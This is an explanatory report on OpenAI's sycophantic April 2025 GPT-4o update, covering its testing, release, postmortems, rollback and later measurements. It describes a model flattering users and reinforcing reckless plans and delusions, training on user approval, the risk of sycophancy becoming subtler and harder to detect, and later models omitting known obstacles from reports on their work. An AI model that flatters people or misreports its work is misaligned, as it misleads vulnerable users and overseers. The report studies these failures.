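Examining the worst chats separately would reveal the 2% in the example, but only if the users in those chats were unhappy with them. A user may click thumbs-up after the model praises their reckless plan. If all of the 2% do so and register the same 1-point gain as everyone else, their chats look as good as the rest, and the trial records an average gain of 1.00 instead of the true 0.78.

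Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality on average than non-sycophantic ones, both in hypothetical situations and in live conversations with a model. None of the traits the researchers examined significantly changed the size of this effect, so splitting an A/B test's results by type of user might not have exposed the problem either.

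An average would also hide the targeted harm that Williams and colleagues produced with 2% of their simulated users. The effect showed little sign of weakening when they made that group even smaller.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training for this update, then looked at the same kind of ratings in the A/B test. A model trained to earn approval should earn more of it, so this part of the test was a weak independent check. Good ratings showed that the training had worked as designed, but not whether the design was good for users. OpenAI later admitted that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show how the model was doing on sycophancy.

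People who liked the model in private may also have valued its praise less once they saw that it would praise anything. Someone in the trial saw only the praise for their own ideas, but after the release, users could compare screenshots. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### The choice of HH

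Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. They report that engineers created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and narrowed them down to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

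OpenAI mentioned no rival candidates in its post. If there were several, using the trial to choose the one users liked best would have mildly optimized for approval. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered users, that choice would have tended to favor the more flattering ones.

The Times also reports that by April 2025, the share of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things it examined in A/B tests, but it explained the launch by citing "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model" and did not mention whether those users came back. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times on the record that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He said this was controversial at a company that had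 until then cared mainly about impressive research.

A February 2026 Wall Street Journal article, carried by To Vima, is consistent with this. People involved in training GPT-4o said that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices. They also said the company credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company watches the return rate because it shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But people also come back to things that are bad for them, and a high return rate alone doesn't show which is happening. A month before the launch, OpenAI and MIT had published research finding that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, but it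 gave OpenAI a reason to be cautious about counting more frequent use as a success.

The last check before HH could reach all users was a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told the Times that the team found HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Times concludes that "performance metrics won out over vibes" in the decision to release HH.

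### Did anyone flag sycophancy?

In both accounts, the numbers looked good, experienced testers had doubts, and OpenAI chose to trust the numbers. The accounts differ on whether those testers had identified the problem.

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A Slack channel about sycophancy seems to contradict this. If the team opened the channel before the launch, and because of HH, then OpenAI's statement is at best true in a narrow sense, since staff may have raised the issue there without entering it as a formal test result. Readers of the postmortem would reasonably have concluded that nobody had spotted the problem.

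Other explanations are more innocent. OpenAI said in the same passage that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the channel may have been one place where it did so. The Times places the channel before the launch in its narrative, but gives no date for it and quotes none of its messages. The people in the channel also may not have been the testers whose reports OpenAI had in mind.

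The two sides may also have described the same complaint in different words. Over-the-top validation is a matter of tone and style, so a tester could have reported flattery without calling it sycophancy. OpenAI's statement would then be literally accurate, but the absence of the word "sycophancy" would matter less than the statement implies.

The evidence from anonymous employees is stronger on some points than on others. The Times says that some sources spoke with OpenAI's approval and that others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs. It cites only one member of Model Behavior for the view that HH felt off, but OpenAI had already confirmed that some testers thought so. Four employees support the claim about return rates, and Turley's interview confirms that the company cared about those rates. Neither shows that return rates decided the release, since users also preferred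 HH's answers.

The evidence for the Slack channel comes from three anonymous employees and has no such confirmation. Three sources make its existence likely, but readers cannot tell whether all three saw it themselves. Their accounts appeared about seven months after the event, when the failure was notorious and they could easily have remembered early doubts as clearer than they were. OpenAI wrote its account within days, but it had a reputation to protect. The channel's date and first messages would largely settle the question.

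The Times reports that the Model Behavior team thought HH felt off. It does not report that the team advised against a launch, or identify who made the decision or what reason they gave. The Decoder's later summary of the investigation went further, saying that Model Behavior "warned against the release" and that management approved it to prioritize engagement metrics.

### A defensible decision or a broken process?

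OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Lambert was sympathetic to OpenAI. He estimated that it had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and many of them showed that the new model was better. Researchers and engineers learn to trust measurements over gut feeling, and having so many makes it easy to believe that nothing important is missing. He found it impressive, in some ways, that such failures don't happen more often. He also suggested that the new model might have been a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

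Lambert, however, thought OpenAI had misread the evidence. He quoted a rule from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos explained that in such cases the company has usually measured the wrong thing, rather than measured the right thing badly. The April update fits this explanation well, because OpenAI's trial probably recorded accurately that users liked HH but could not show whether HH was good for them.

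Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, went further and judged the process close to "a five-alarm fire". He argued that when a company's experts say a model feels wrong, the company must at least find out why before launch. He would give those experts a veto, so anyone who wanted to proceed would have to persuade them first. He also objected that OpenAI tests for particular faults it has anticipated rather than for worrying behavior in general, so the next unexpected fault could get through the same way.

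John Pressman, another commentator, replied in effect that OpenAI had not given outsiders enough detail to tell whether this was a minor deployment mistake or a sign of something much worse. Mowshowitz agreed that it was still unclear what in training had caused the problem, but thought the company had disclosed enough about the launch decision to condemn it.

Whether Lambert's defense of the release holds up depends on what the testers reported. If they said only that the model felt slightly off, the defense is reasonable, because OpenAI was weighing a vague complaint against a large amount of favorable data. If they had already identified sycophancy, the complaint was specific, the Model Spec forbade the behavior, and OpenAI knew it had no test for it. The favorable data would then have been almost irrelevant, since none of it measured sycophancy. The Slack channel is therefore relevant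 to whether the release was defensible, as well as to the accuracy of one sentence in the postmortem.

Even on OpenAI's own account, the company could have delayed the update for a few days rather than either launching or withholding it. In that time, staff could have checked testers' feeling that something was off by reading a sample of conversations from the trial or adapting the public tests from 2023. OpenAI mentioned no urgent reason to release the update that week, and a short delay would have done little harm.

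A veto for expert testers has problems too. Hullman thought that people who use a model closely may notice subtle changes better than benchmarks or ordinary raters, but doubted that their judgments are stable or reveal how risky an update is. Their sense of what is appropriate may shift as models change and will differ somewhat from person to person. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had raised similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well. If such doubts were rare, these deserved an investigation before the launch, but the company could have learned little from them if testers raised doubts before most launches.

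## How were the two explanations received at the time?

Specialists found OpenAI's first explanation thin and mostly welcomed the second. Some press headlines, however, became harsher after 2 May, because OpenAI had disclosed that it released the update despite its own testers' doubts. Neither post ended the suspicion that OpenAI had wanted a flattering model. Later studies of online discussion do not isolate any effect of the posts on what people thought of ChatGPT or how much they used it.

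### The failure itself

Some critics objected to the model's behavior itself, so a better explanation would not have answered their objections. The day before the rollback, Adler told Fortune it was "concerning" that OpenAI had trained and deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. Willison likened the chatbot to "a digital yes-man available 24/7" and worried that people would make important decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

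Goldman's article, which carried both comments, appeared on 1 May, between the two posts. It quoted OpenAI's explanation only briefly and dealt mainly with whether anyone could fix sycophancy. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford University group that studies trustworthy AI, told Goldman that targeted changes might bring small improvements, but that a full solution would require more substantial changes to how developers build and train models. Because this criticism applied to the whole industry, OpenAI could not have answered it by describing one release more fully.

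Connor Leahy, who heads the AI safety company Conjecture, reported receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" per day as usual after the update arrived, but called this purely anecdotal. The X commentator Roon replied that the increase wasn't clearly a bad thing. Mowshowitz answered that more theories would be welcome if they were as good as the earlier ones, but was confident that they were not.

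### The thin post and the detailed one

On 30 April, Willison called the first post "relatively thin" and found it more notable that OpenAI had put anything about the problem on its news site. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story. OpenAI had not said whether the fix included removing the instruction to match the user's "vibe". Willison wrote that, without a denial, he had decided to believe it did.

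The second post broadly confirmed Willison's view. OpenAI described the prompt change as a quick way to reduce the harm before the full rollback, and Willison then called it a temporary fix. Of the precautions OpenAI listed, he thought the promise of proper release notes was the most significant. He was "delighted" with the new explanation, which reminded him of "a good outage postmortem". The Constellation Research analysis *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) made the same comparison that day. It praised the explanation, saying "Credit OpenAI for the transparency", but also said that OpenAI had "botched" the reward signals.

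Mowshowitz distinguished more sharply between the two posts. He had called the first "paper thin" because it contained little that outsiders didn't already know and suggested that OpenAI had learned little. He thanked the company for the second and judged it "far better than nothing", but thought OpenAI had still not shared enough or drawn general enough lessons. OpenAI had admitted that it was wrong to launch despite the testers' doubts, but he saw no specific promise not to do so again. He did accept that the new rule allowing qualitative concerns to block a launch gave testers a form of veto.

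Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had not renounced clicks as a reward, which he considered the underlying fault. His other objection was to the planned opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before launch. He argued that an alpha is itself a release for many purposes, so OpenAI should not give volunteers a model it would be unwilling to give everyone.

Former employees who had criticized the company also approved of the second post. Ryan Lowe, who had been critical of OpenAI over the episode, wrote that he was glad it had written this up and shared more information. Adler respected OpenAI's plain admission that it had run no sycophancy tests.

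The admission about testing was embarrassing but also partly reassuring. Pressman noted that it would be bad news if OpenAI had already been taking all reasonable steps. In that case, nobody would know what to do differently. But OpenAI had skipped an obvious test and could start running it, so Mowshowitz counted the size of its mistakes as good news.

Adler was less sure. Before learning that OpenAI had not run the right tests, he had feared that preventing AI misbehavior might be "way harder than today's world can manage". He saw the missing tests as only part of the explanation and went on to ask what those tests would have shown.

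Lambert gave OpenAI the most credit. He wrote that it had handled the response "very well" and predicted that people would cite the second post as one of the best summaries of how leading developers decide whether to release a model. He hoped it would be a starting point for more openness across the industry. But he had criticized OpenAI's release process as lax shortly before, and he called the April update the company's least transparent release in a while.

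Lambert also credited the Model Spec, which OpenAI had published before the failure. He compared the episode with the backlash against Google's Gemini, which had inserted diversity into answers about history where it was factually wrong. He argued that people would have found the error far more forgivable if Google had already said publicly that it wanted accurate answers about history. A published goal makes it easier to believe that a company did not intend a failure, but it also makes the failure easier to prove. Adler had used the Model Spec to show that the model went against OpenAI's stated aims.

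The two posts allow an unusually close comparison because OpenAI published them three days apart to explain the same failure. The second post's extra detail, which confirmed the prompt change Willison had had to guess at, probably accounts for some of its warmer reception. But by 2 May users also had the older model back, and OpenAI had had time to investigate. Readers also judged the second post against the first. Willison said he was delighted partly because he had found the earlier one thin, so a company that published only the long version might have received less gratitude.

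The evidence also comes from only five people, all of whom follow AI closely and wanted technical detail. Willison and Mowshowitz commented on both posts, while Lowe, Adler and Lambert directed their praise mainly at the second. Their reactions don't show what ordinary users would have thought of 2,000 words about reward signals and A/B tests.

### The headlines

Reporters treated the first post mainly as news about a bad model. Engadget called ChatGPT an "ass-kissing weirdo" in its headline. Peters's *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be ‘uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress’*, in The Verge, began with OpenAI's own description of the harm. VentureBeat and Neowin were milder, and both ended their headlines with "explains what went wrong".

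After the second post, The Verge and VentureBeat both shifted their focus from the model to the company's conduct. Roth led with the admission in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*, and The Verge put the testers' doubts in the line below the headline. VentureBeat put those doubts in the headline itself, *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*. Franzen (2025) called the decision to overrule the testers the post's most striking admission and asked why a company would have expert testers if it did not give their judgment more weight than the crowd's. Altman had not answered that question on X when the story appeared.

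These reporters learned about the testers from OpenAI's own post. They could not have written those headlines that week if the company had published only the 29 April version. The press took its most damaging angle from the passage that specialists praised as candid.

Other outlets led with the explanation. Futurism's headline, *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, was neutral about OpenAI's conduct, but the article was critical. Tangermann wrote that the company had admitted it "simply didn't do its homework" and had ignored its expert testers. "Ignored" is too strong, because OpenAI said it had decided to give the testers' impressions less weight than the favorable data. Tangermann also thought OpenAI was presenting itself as a victim of its own success, while critics saw possible carelessness in how it released updates.

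The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* focused on lessons, but it reported without qualification that ChatGPT's memory feature had made the flattery stronger. OpenAI had said only that this happened in some cases.

Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, was one of two other outlets that simplified more drastically. Its headline confession, "We messed up", differs from Altman's "we missed the mark", possibly because of translation. The article also said OpenAI had promised to release no future model without consensus from all its safety checks. OpenAI had made the much weaker commitment to treat behavior problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch.

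Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) took its headline from OpenAI's own account of the April update. The short article described the flattering model as ChatGPT's latest release, although Semafor published it on 6 May, a week after OpenAI had withdrawn the model. Someone who read only this article could have concluded that the problem was continuing.

Of the seven pieces on the second post, only VentureBeat's led its main headline with the overruled testers. The Verge and Ynetnews led with an admission of fault. Futurism, The Decoder and Constellation Research led with the explanation or its lessons, and Semafor led with the model's behavior. This is only a small selection of the coverage, but it doesn't suggest that the press reacted uniformly to the admission.

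### Users on OpenAI's forum

People responded to the first post in a thread on OpenAI's discussion forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*. Several were relieved. One had wondered whether the problem was "just me" and had considered switching to another service. Another joked that ChatGPT was back to "a more balanced evaluation of my genius inventions".

The user who had thought of leaving gave the most careful criticism of the model's behavior, and objected less to the compliments than to the constant judging. The user said the model treated ordinary activities as successes or failures, tied people's worth to what they did, and often told them they were better than others. The user argued that people who came to depend on such praise would find human company disappointing. The user suggested that the model ask people how they felt about something before telling them what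 it showed about them, and that OpenAI train the model on more material from counseling.

Some users did not want less warmth, and a correction could be a loss for them. One said ChatGPT had given them better therapy than many human therapists, and recommended asking it to challenge one's views. Another said they had put "soul" into their work with the chatbot and told the programmers not to interfere with it.

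People who complained about the explanation mostly wanted more control over updates and more information about them. One person asked for a change log and the chance to postpone an update. Another replied that ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so users cannot postpone a new model as they might postpone software on their own computers. Others suggested numbered versions, so that people could stay with a stable one, and an opt-in program for early testing. A harsher critic said OpenAI should restructure how it evaluates models instead of publishing an "oopsy".

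In its second post, OpenAI promised an opt-in test phase, better evaluations and fuller notes on updates, including their known limitations. It did not offer numbered versions or a way to refuse a change. Some of these promises matched requests made on the forum, but that doesn't prove OpenAI acted on them, since specialists were asking for similar things. The forum attracts people unusually interested in how ChatGPT works, and a handful of comments cannot represent 500 million users.

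### Suspicion about motives

The harshest forum critic wrote that the "more likely explanation" for the flattery "is strategic", and thought OpenAI was using praise to keep people talking until they trusted the product, depended on it and eventually paid. The comment offered no evidence beyond the model's behavior. But OpenAI's first post gave readers little reason to reject the theory, because it explained the failure in one sentence about short-term feedback.

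The second post described a plausible accident in more detail, and some people who had trained models found that kind of accident familiar. Andrew Mayne, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, responded with a story, reprinted by Franzen, about a colleague who wanted to replace the word "polite" with "helpful" in an example prompt. Mayne showed that a model told only to be helpful could become so compliant that a user could steer it into sexual content within a few turns, and the word "polite" stayed. "These models are weird," Mayne concluded. The story concerns a prompt, not reward signals, so it supports OpenAI's account only by showing that a small, well-meant change can have a large effect.

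Lambert likewise rejected the idea of a deliberate plan, but he acknowledged that competition was creating pressure to keep users. Mowshowitz gave that pressure more weight. Semafor quoted him accusing OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement" and so heading toward "increasingly misaligned models", whose aims depart further from what people want. His criticism could hold even if no one at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users.

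Esben Kran, founder of the AI safety research firm Apart Research, told VentureBeat he was "somewhat afraid" that OpenAI, having been caught and admitted the problem, might make sycophancy "more competently developed" and reintroduce it "without the public noticing". He reasoned that AI companies have to justify enormous valuations, and that advertising and online shopping will give them more reasons to manipulate users.

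Adler had told Goldman that the same result could come about without bad intent, because a developer training a model not to flatter people might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Either way, users would not notice the flattery and post screenshots of it, which had served as the warning in April. Even a frank postmortem cannot settle this worry, because outsiders would need to test the model again after each update.

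Kran's research shows why a single test is not enough. His team had built DarkBench, a set of tests for six manipulative habits in chatbots, including sycophancy. Of the models they tested from five companies, GPT-4o had the lowest rate of sycophancy. VentureBeat took the contrast with the April update as a sign of how much a model can change between minor versions. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o throughout, so anyone relying on the DarkBench result in late April would have had a good score for a model that had since become more sycophantic. Lambert wished OpenAI had given the faulty version an official identifier.

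### Did the posts change opinion or use?

The best data on public opinion comes from Reddit, but it is too coarse to show how people received the two explanations. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities, written between October 2022 and December 2025. It used a language model to label each post about a single AI system as positive, neutral or negative. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the positive share barely changed.

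The negative share of discussion about OpenAI's models rose gradually, by about 0.116 percentage points a week. At that rate, it would have grown by roughly 0.6 points in the five weeks after the April update even without the update. Discussion of Google's models also became more negative, though more slowly, while discussion of Anthropic's became more favorable. Rahimzadeh and colleagues looked for shifts around releases of new models such as GPT-5, whereas the April update changed an existing model without renaming it. Their long-term trend therefore cannot show whether the failure hurt OpenAI's reputation, let alone whether either explanation helped it.

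Usage is no easier to study from outside, and *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit partly because reliable data on the use of such products is scarce. The paper notes that ChatGPT's growth had not yet slowed, which makes a large and lasting loss of users after April 2025 unlikely. But the total can grow even if some users leave, and growth figures cannot separate the effects of the failure, the rollback and the two posts.

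In its second post, OpenAI said that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had grown over the past year. Dai and colleagues' findings fit that timing. In 137,154 posts from the r/ChatGPT community, they found that posts about mental health support and emotional attachment began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. However, their monitoring method, which they developed later and with hindsight, could have detected the increase from public posts by October 2024, about six months before the April update.

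## Did the rollback and the promised changes fix the problem?

The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but Altman had also called the restored version too sycophantic. GPT-4o remained the default in ChatGPT until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. GPT-5 flattered users much less in both OpenAI's own tests and independent ones, though it still did so often in long conversations. OpenAI has kept some of its six promises of 2 May at least in part, while others concern decisions inside the company that outsiders can't check.

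### The model users got back

On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that users now had an earlier version of GPT-4o "with more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as the version released in late March, which staff called GG. They also report that GG was one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose the March update's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

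"More balanced" was probably true compared with HH, the version OpenAI had just withdrawn, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the problem was over. OpenAI did not mention in either postmortem that its chief executive thought the restored model was also too flattering, or that it had chosen to accept some flattery in exchange for better mathematics and code. This is a serious omission in the second post, where OpenAI was frank about much else.

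The version of GPT-4o that the rollback restored may not have behaved exactly as it had in March, because OpenAI had also adjusted its system prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mentions this adjustment and acknowledges that changing a system prompt has less effect than further post-training.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that throughout the spring and summer ChatGPT acted as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people, who came back daily for many hours. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The article doesn't give the number of cases that began after the rollback, and some of these people might have become ill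 anyway. The count is therefore poor evidence about the rollback's effect, but it gives little reason to think that withdrawing the update had made ChatGPT safe for vulnerable people.

On 8 May, Adler asked in the title of a post whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed now". Readers could not tell from the two postmortems, because OpenAI had not published a sycophancy score for HH, GG or any other version.

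### OpenAI's measurements of GPT-5

OpenAI published sycophancy scores on 7 August 2025, in the system card for GPT-5. This time it had trained the model directly against sycophancy. It scored the model's replies in conversations representative of real use for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

It then compared the new models with the most recent GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad answer. Lower scores are better.

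| Model | Sycophancy score | Change from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | |
| gpt-5-main, the fast model that succeeded it | 0.052 | 64% lower |
| gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model | 0.040 | 72% lower |

OpenAI did not explain what a score of 0.145 means in practice. The test messages were picked for their potential to cause trouble, so the score isn't the share of everyday replies that flatter the user. The GPT-4o in the table is the version that was current when OpenAI ran the test, not the withdrawn April update, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o again after the rollback.

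OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests with live users. It was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary and gave only the relative change, so they don't show how often gpt-5-main was still sycophantic. For free users, the rate could have fallen from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

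These are large improvements, but OpenAI used sycophancy scores both to train the model and to measure its progress, and did not say whether the same grader produced both sets. If the same grader did, the model may have learned to avoid only obvious flattery, as Adler had feared in April. Mowshowitz shared that long-term worry in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, but accepted that even making the obnoxious flattery subtler was a large improvement for now.

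OpenAI also kept using user preferences in training. GPT-5 included a router, a program that decides which of several models answers each message. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included how often people preferred a response and when they switched models. This uses approval less directly than rewarding a model for thumbs-up clicks, because the router only chooses which model answers. The router could still favor a more agreeable model if users preferred it, although it was also trained on measured correctness.

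### Independent tests

The most detailed outside check is *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by a team based mainly at Princeton University. Most researchers test models through the API, the interface for software developers, because it is cheap and easy to automate. The Princeton team also tested ChatGPT through the website that ordinary people use, pasting in every message by hand.

The researchers used 14 opening prompts about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user and kept each conversation going for 20 turns. The researchers ran each prompt with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the website and through the API, which produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Two research assistants graded every reply for four kinds of bad behavior (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four kinds of good behavior, such as pushing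 back or referring the user to outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

On the website, GPT-5 showed about two thirds less bad behavior per turn than GPT-4o, after weighting for strength. This is close to the decline in sycophancy that OpenAI had reported from its A/B tests. The agreement is encouraging, but OpenAI sampled everyday replies for sycophancy alone, while the Princeton team counted four kinds of bad behavior in conversations designed to be difficult.

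GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn, and it flattered the user more often than it pushed back. Strong instances count for more than weak ones, so the share of replies with any flattery may have been lower than this suggests. Some conversations were also much worse than the average. GPT-5's mean escalation score was only 0.28 per turn, but the standard deviation between conversations was 0.44.

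GPT-5 timed its referrals to outside help better than GPT-4o. Both models made them about equally often, but GPT-4o's peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. In one conversation, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line, then claimed to be in an ambulance and later at the hospital while still typing messages. GPT-5 responded positively and did not detect that this was implausible.

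The study is small, and the two graders agreed only moderately (their scores for individual behaviors had a correlation of 0.41). The simulated user was not modeled on real conversations. The team could not test the effect of stored memories or the April update itself, which OpenAI had withdrawn long before.

Its results also show that such findings can quickly go out of date. In mid-August 2025, an earlier project tested GPT-5 through the API and recorded roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good. When the Princeton team repeated the test in early October, under the same model name, good behavior outweighed bad by a similar margin. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, which may explain some of the reversal, but the researchers did not establish the cause. The website and the API also gave different results at the same time.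 GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, which means many published tests of it may have exaggerated the bad behavior users encountered.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe two further evaluations, which concern mental health more than flattery. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but it couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had earlier worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

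*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten newer models from different companies on their responses to scenarios about conflicts at work and in personal life. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed low to moderate sycophancy, well below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the worst. The models tended to be more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work, and OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to treat that kind of personal conversation with more care. The ranking can't measure OpenAI's progress since the rollback because it doesn't include GPT-4o or the several newer models OpenAI has since released.

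### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours after overwhelming requests from paying customers. It restored GPT-4o as an option for them and kept GPT-5 as the default.

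OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move important uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, to another model. Attachment was also involved. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

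The pressure also came from inside the company. In October 2025, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times that he said the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

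Turley's message gave the company a reason to make ChatGPT more likable again, six months after the April failure. A target for daily users does not require a flattering model, though, because people also return to a chatbot that is accurate or quick. A model can also be warm without being sycophantic, for example by criticizing a bad plan in a friendly way.

OpenAI's next version, GPT-5.1, was meant to be "warmer, more conversational", and the company invited users to ask its staff about it on Reddit. According to The Decoder, the post drew more than 1,200 comments and over 1,300 downvotes within hours. Staff answered only a small fraction of the questions and left many of the most popular ones unanswered.

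Much of the anger concerned a safety router that sent sensitive messages to a different model without asking. Subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o got answers marked as retried with another model, sometimes after only venting about work or describing violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. They wanted a way to switch the router off. Many also asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o as it had been, because they found it more empathetic and consistent than GPT-5. Some neurodivergent users said they relied on ChatGPT to organize their thoughts and that this had become harder.

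Complaints in OpenAI's Reddit community show why the problem was hard to fix, although the people who post them are not typical of ChatGPT's users, most of whom never choose a model. A safeguard that diverts emotional messages protects some users but is patronizing to others, and OpenAI can't easily tell from a single message which kind of user wrote it. GPT-4o's admirers valued the warmth that made it risky, and one OpenAI developer later called the model "misaligned."

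OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but developers could still use it through the API. By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers and most people stay with the default.

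GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT for nine and a half months after the rollback, first as the default and then because users asked for it. Users who switched from it to the warmer GPT-5.1 soon had to switch again, because OpenAI retired that model too on 11 March.

### The six promises

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI listed six changes to its process. The assessments below are based on what OpenAI has published since then and on outside reporting.

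| What OpenAI promised | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Treat behavior problems as launch-blocking | Partly kept |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases | Impossible to judge from outside |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Impossible to judge from outside |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Kept |
| Test better whether models follow the Model Spec | Partly kept |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Partly kept |

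OpenAI's first and most demanding promise was to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as problems that could stop a release. It committed to acting on rough measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It has since blocked a launch partly over behavior, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 in part because of deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same month, also describes alignment evaluations that can block a model even from use inside the company.

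OpenAI introduced those evaluations as part of its safeguards for a model with exceptional hacking ability, a very different concern from flattery. There is no public case of a personality problem delaying a release. OpenAI has also released models despite a known decline in candor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's rule allows behavior problems to block a launch but doesn't require every such problem to do so, and OpenAI has not explained how severe one would have to be.

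OpenAI's promise of an alpha phase was too vague to break, since it said only that it planned one "in some cases", for users interested in giving direct feedback before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model in April 2026. This was a form of outside testing, but it differs from letting ordinary ChatGPT users volunteer. People testing a model for work might also never ask it about a breakup or a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI may have privately run a test closer to the alpha phase it described.

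Outsiders can't see the discussions that would show whether OpenAI now listens more to its own testers. The best evidence would be a release that OpenAI delayed because testers disliked the model even though its metrics were good. OpenAI has consulted more experts. More than 170 mental health specialists helped with the update of 3 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), and the company reported that responses falling short of its standards declined by 65 to 80%. But these specialists helped improve the model's responses to distress, and their work doesn't show how OpenAI responds when an experienced tester thinks a finished model feels wrong.

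OpenAI has made the most progress in testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was already working on sycophancy evaluations in April 2025 and sped up that work because of the failure. By August it had an offline test for sycophancy and a way to measure it during A/B tests. The A/B measurement filled a gap OpenAI had admitted in its April tests, because the company could now see whether users' approval and the model's sycophancy rose together.

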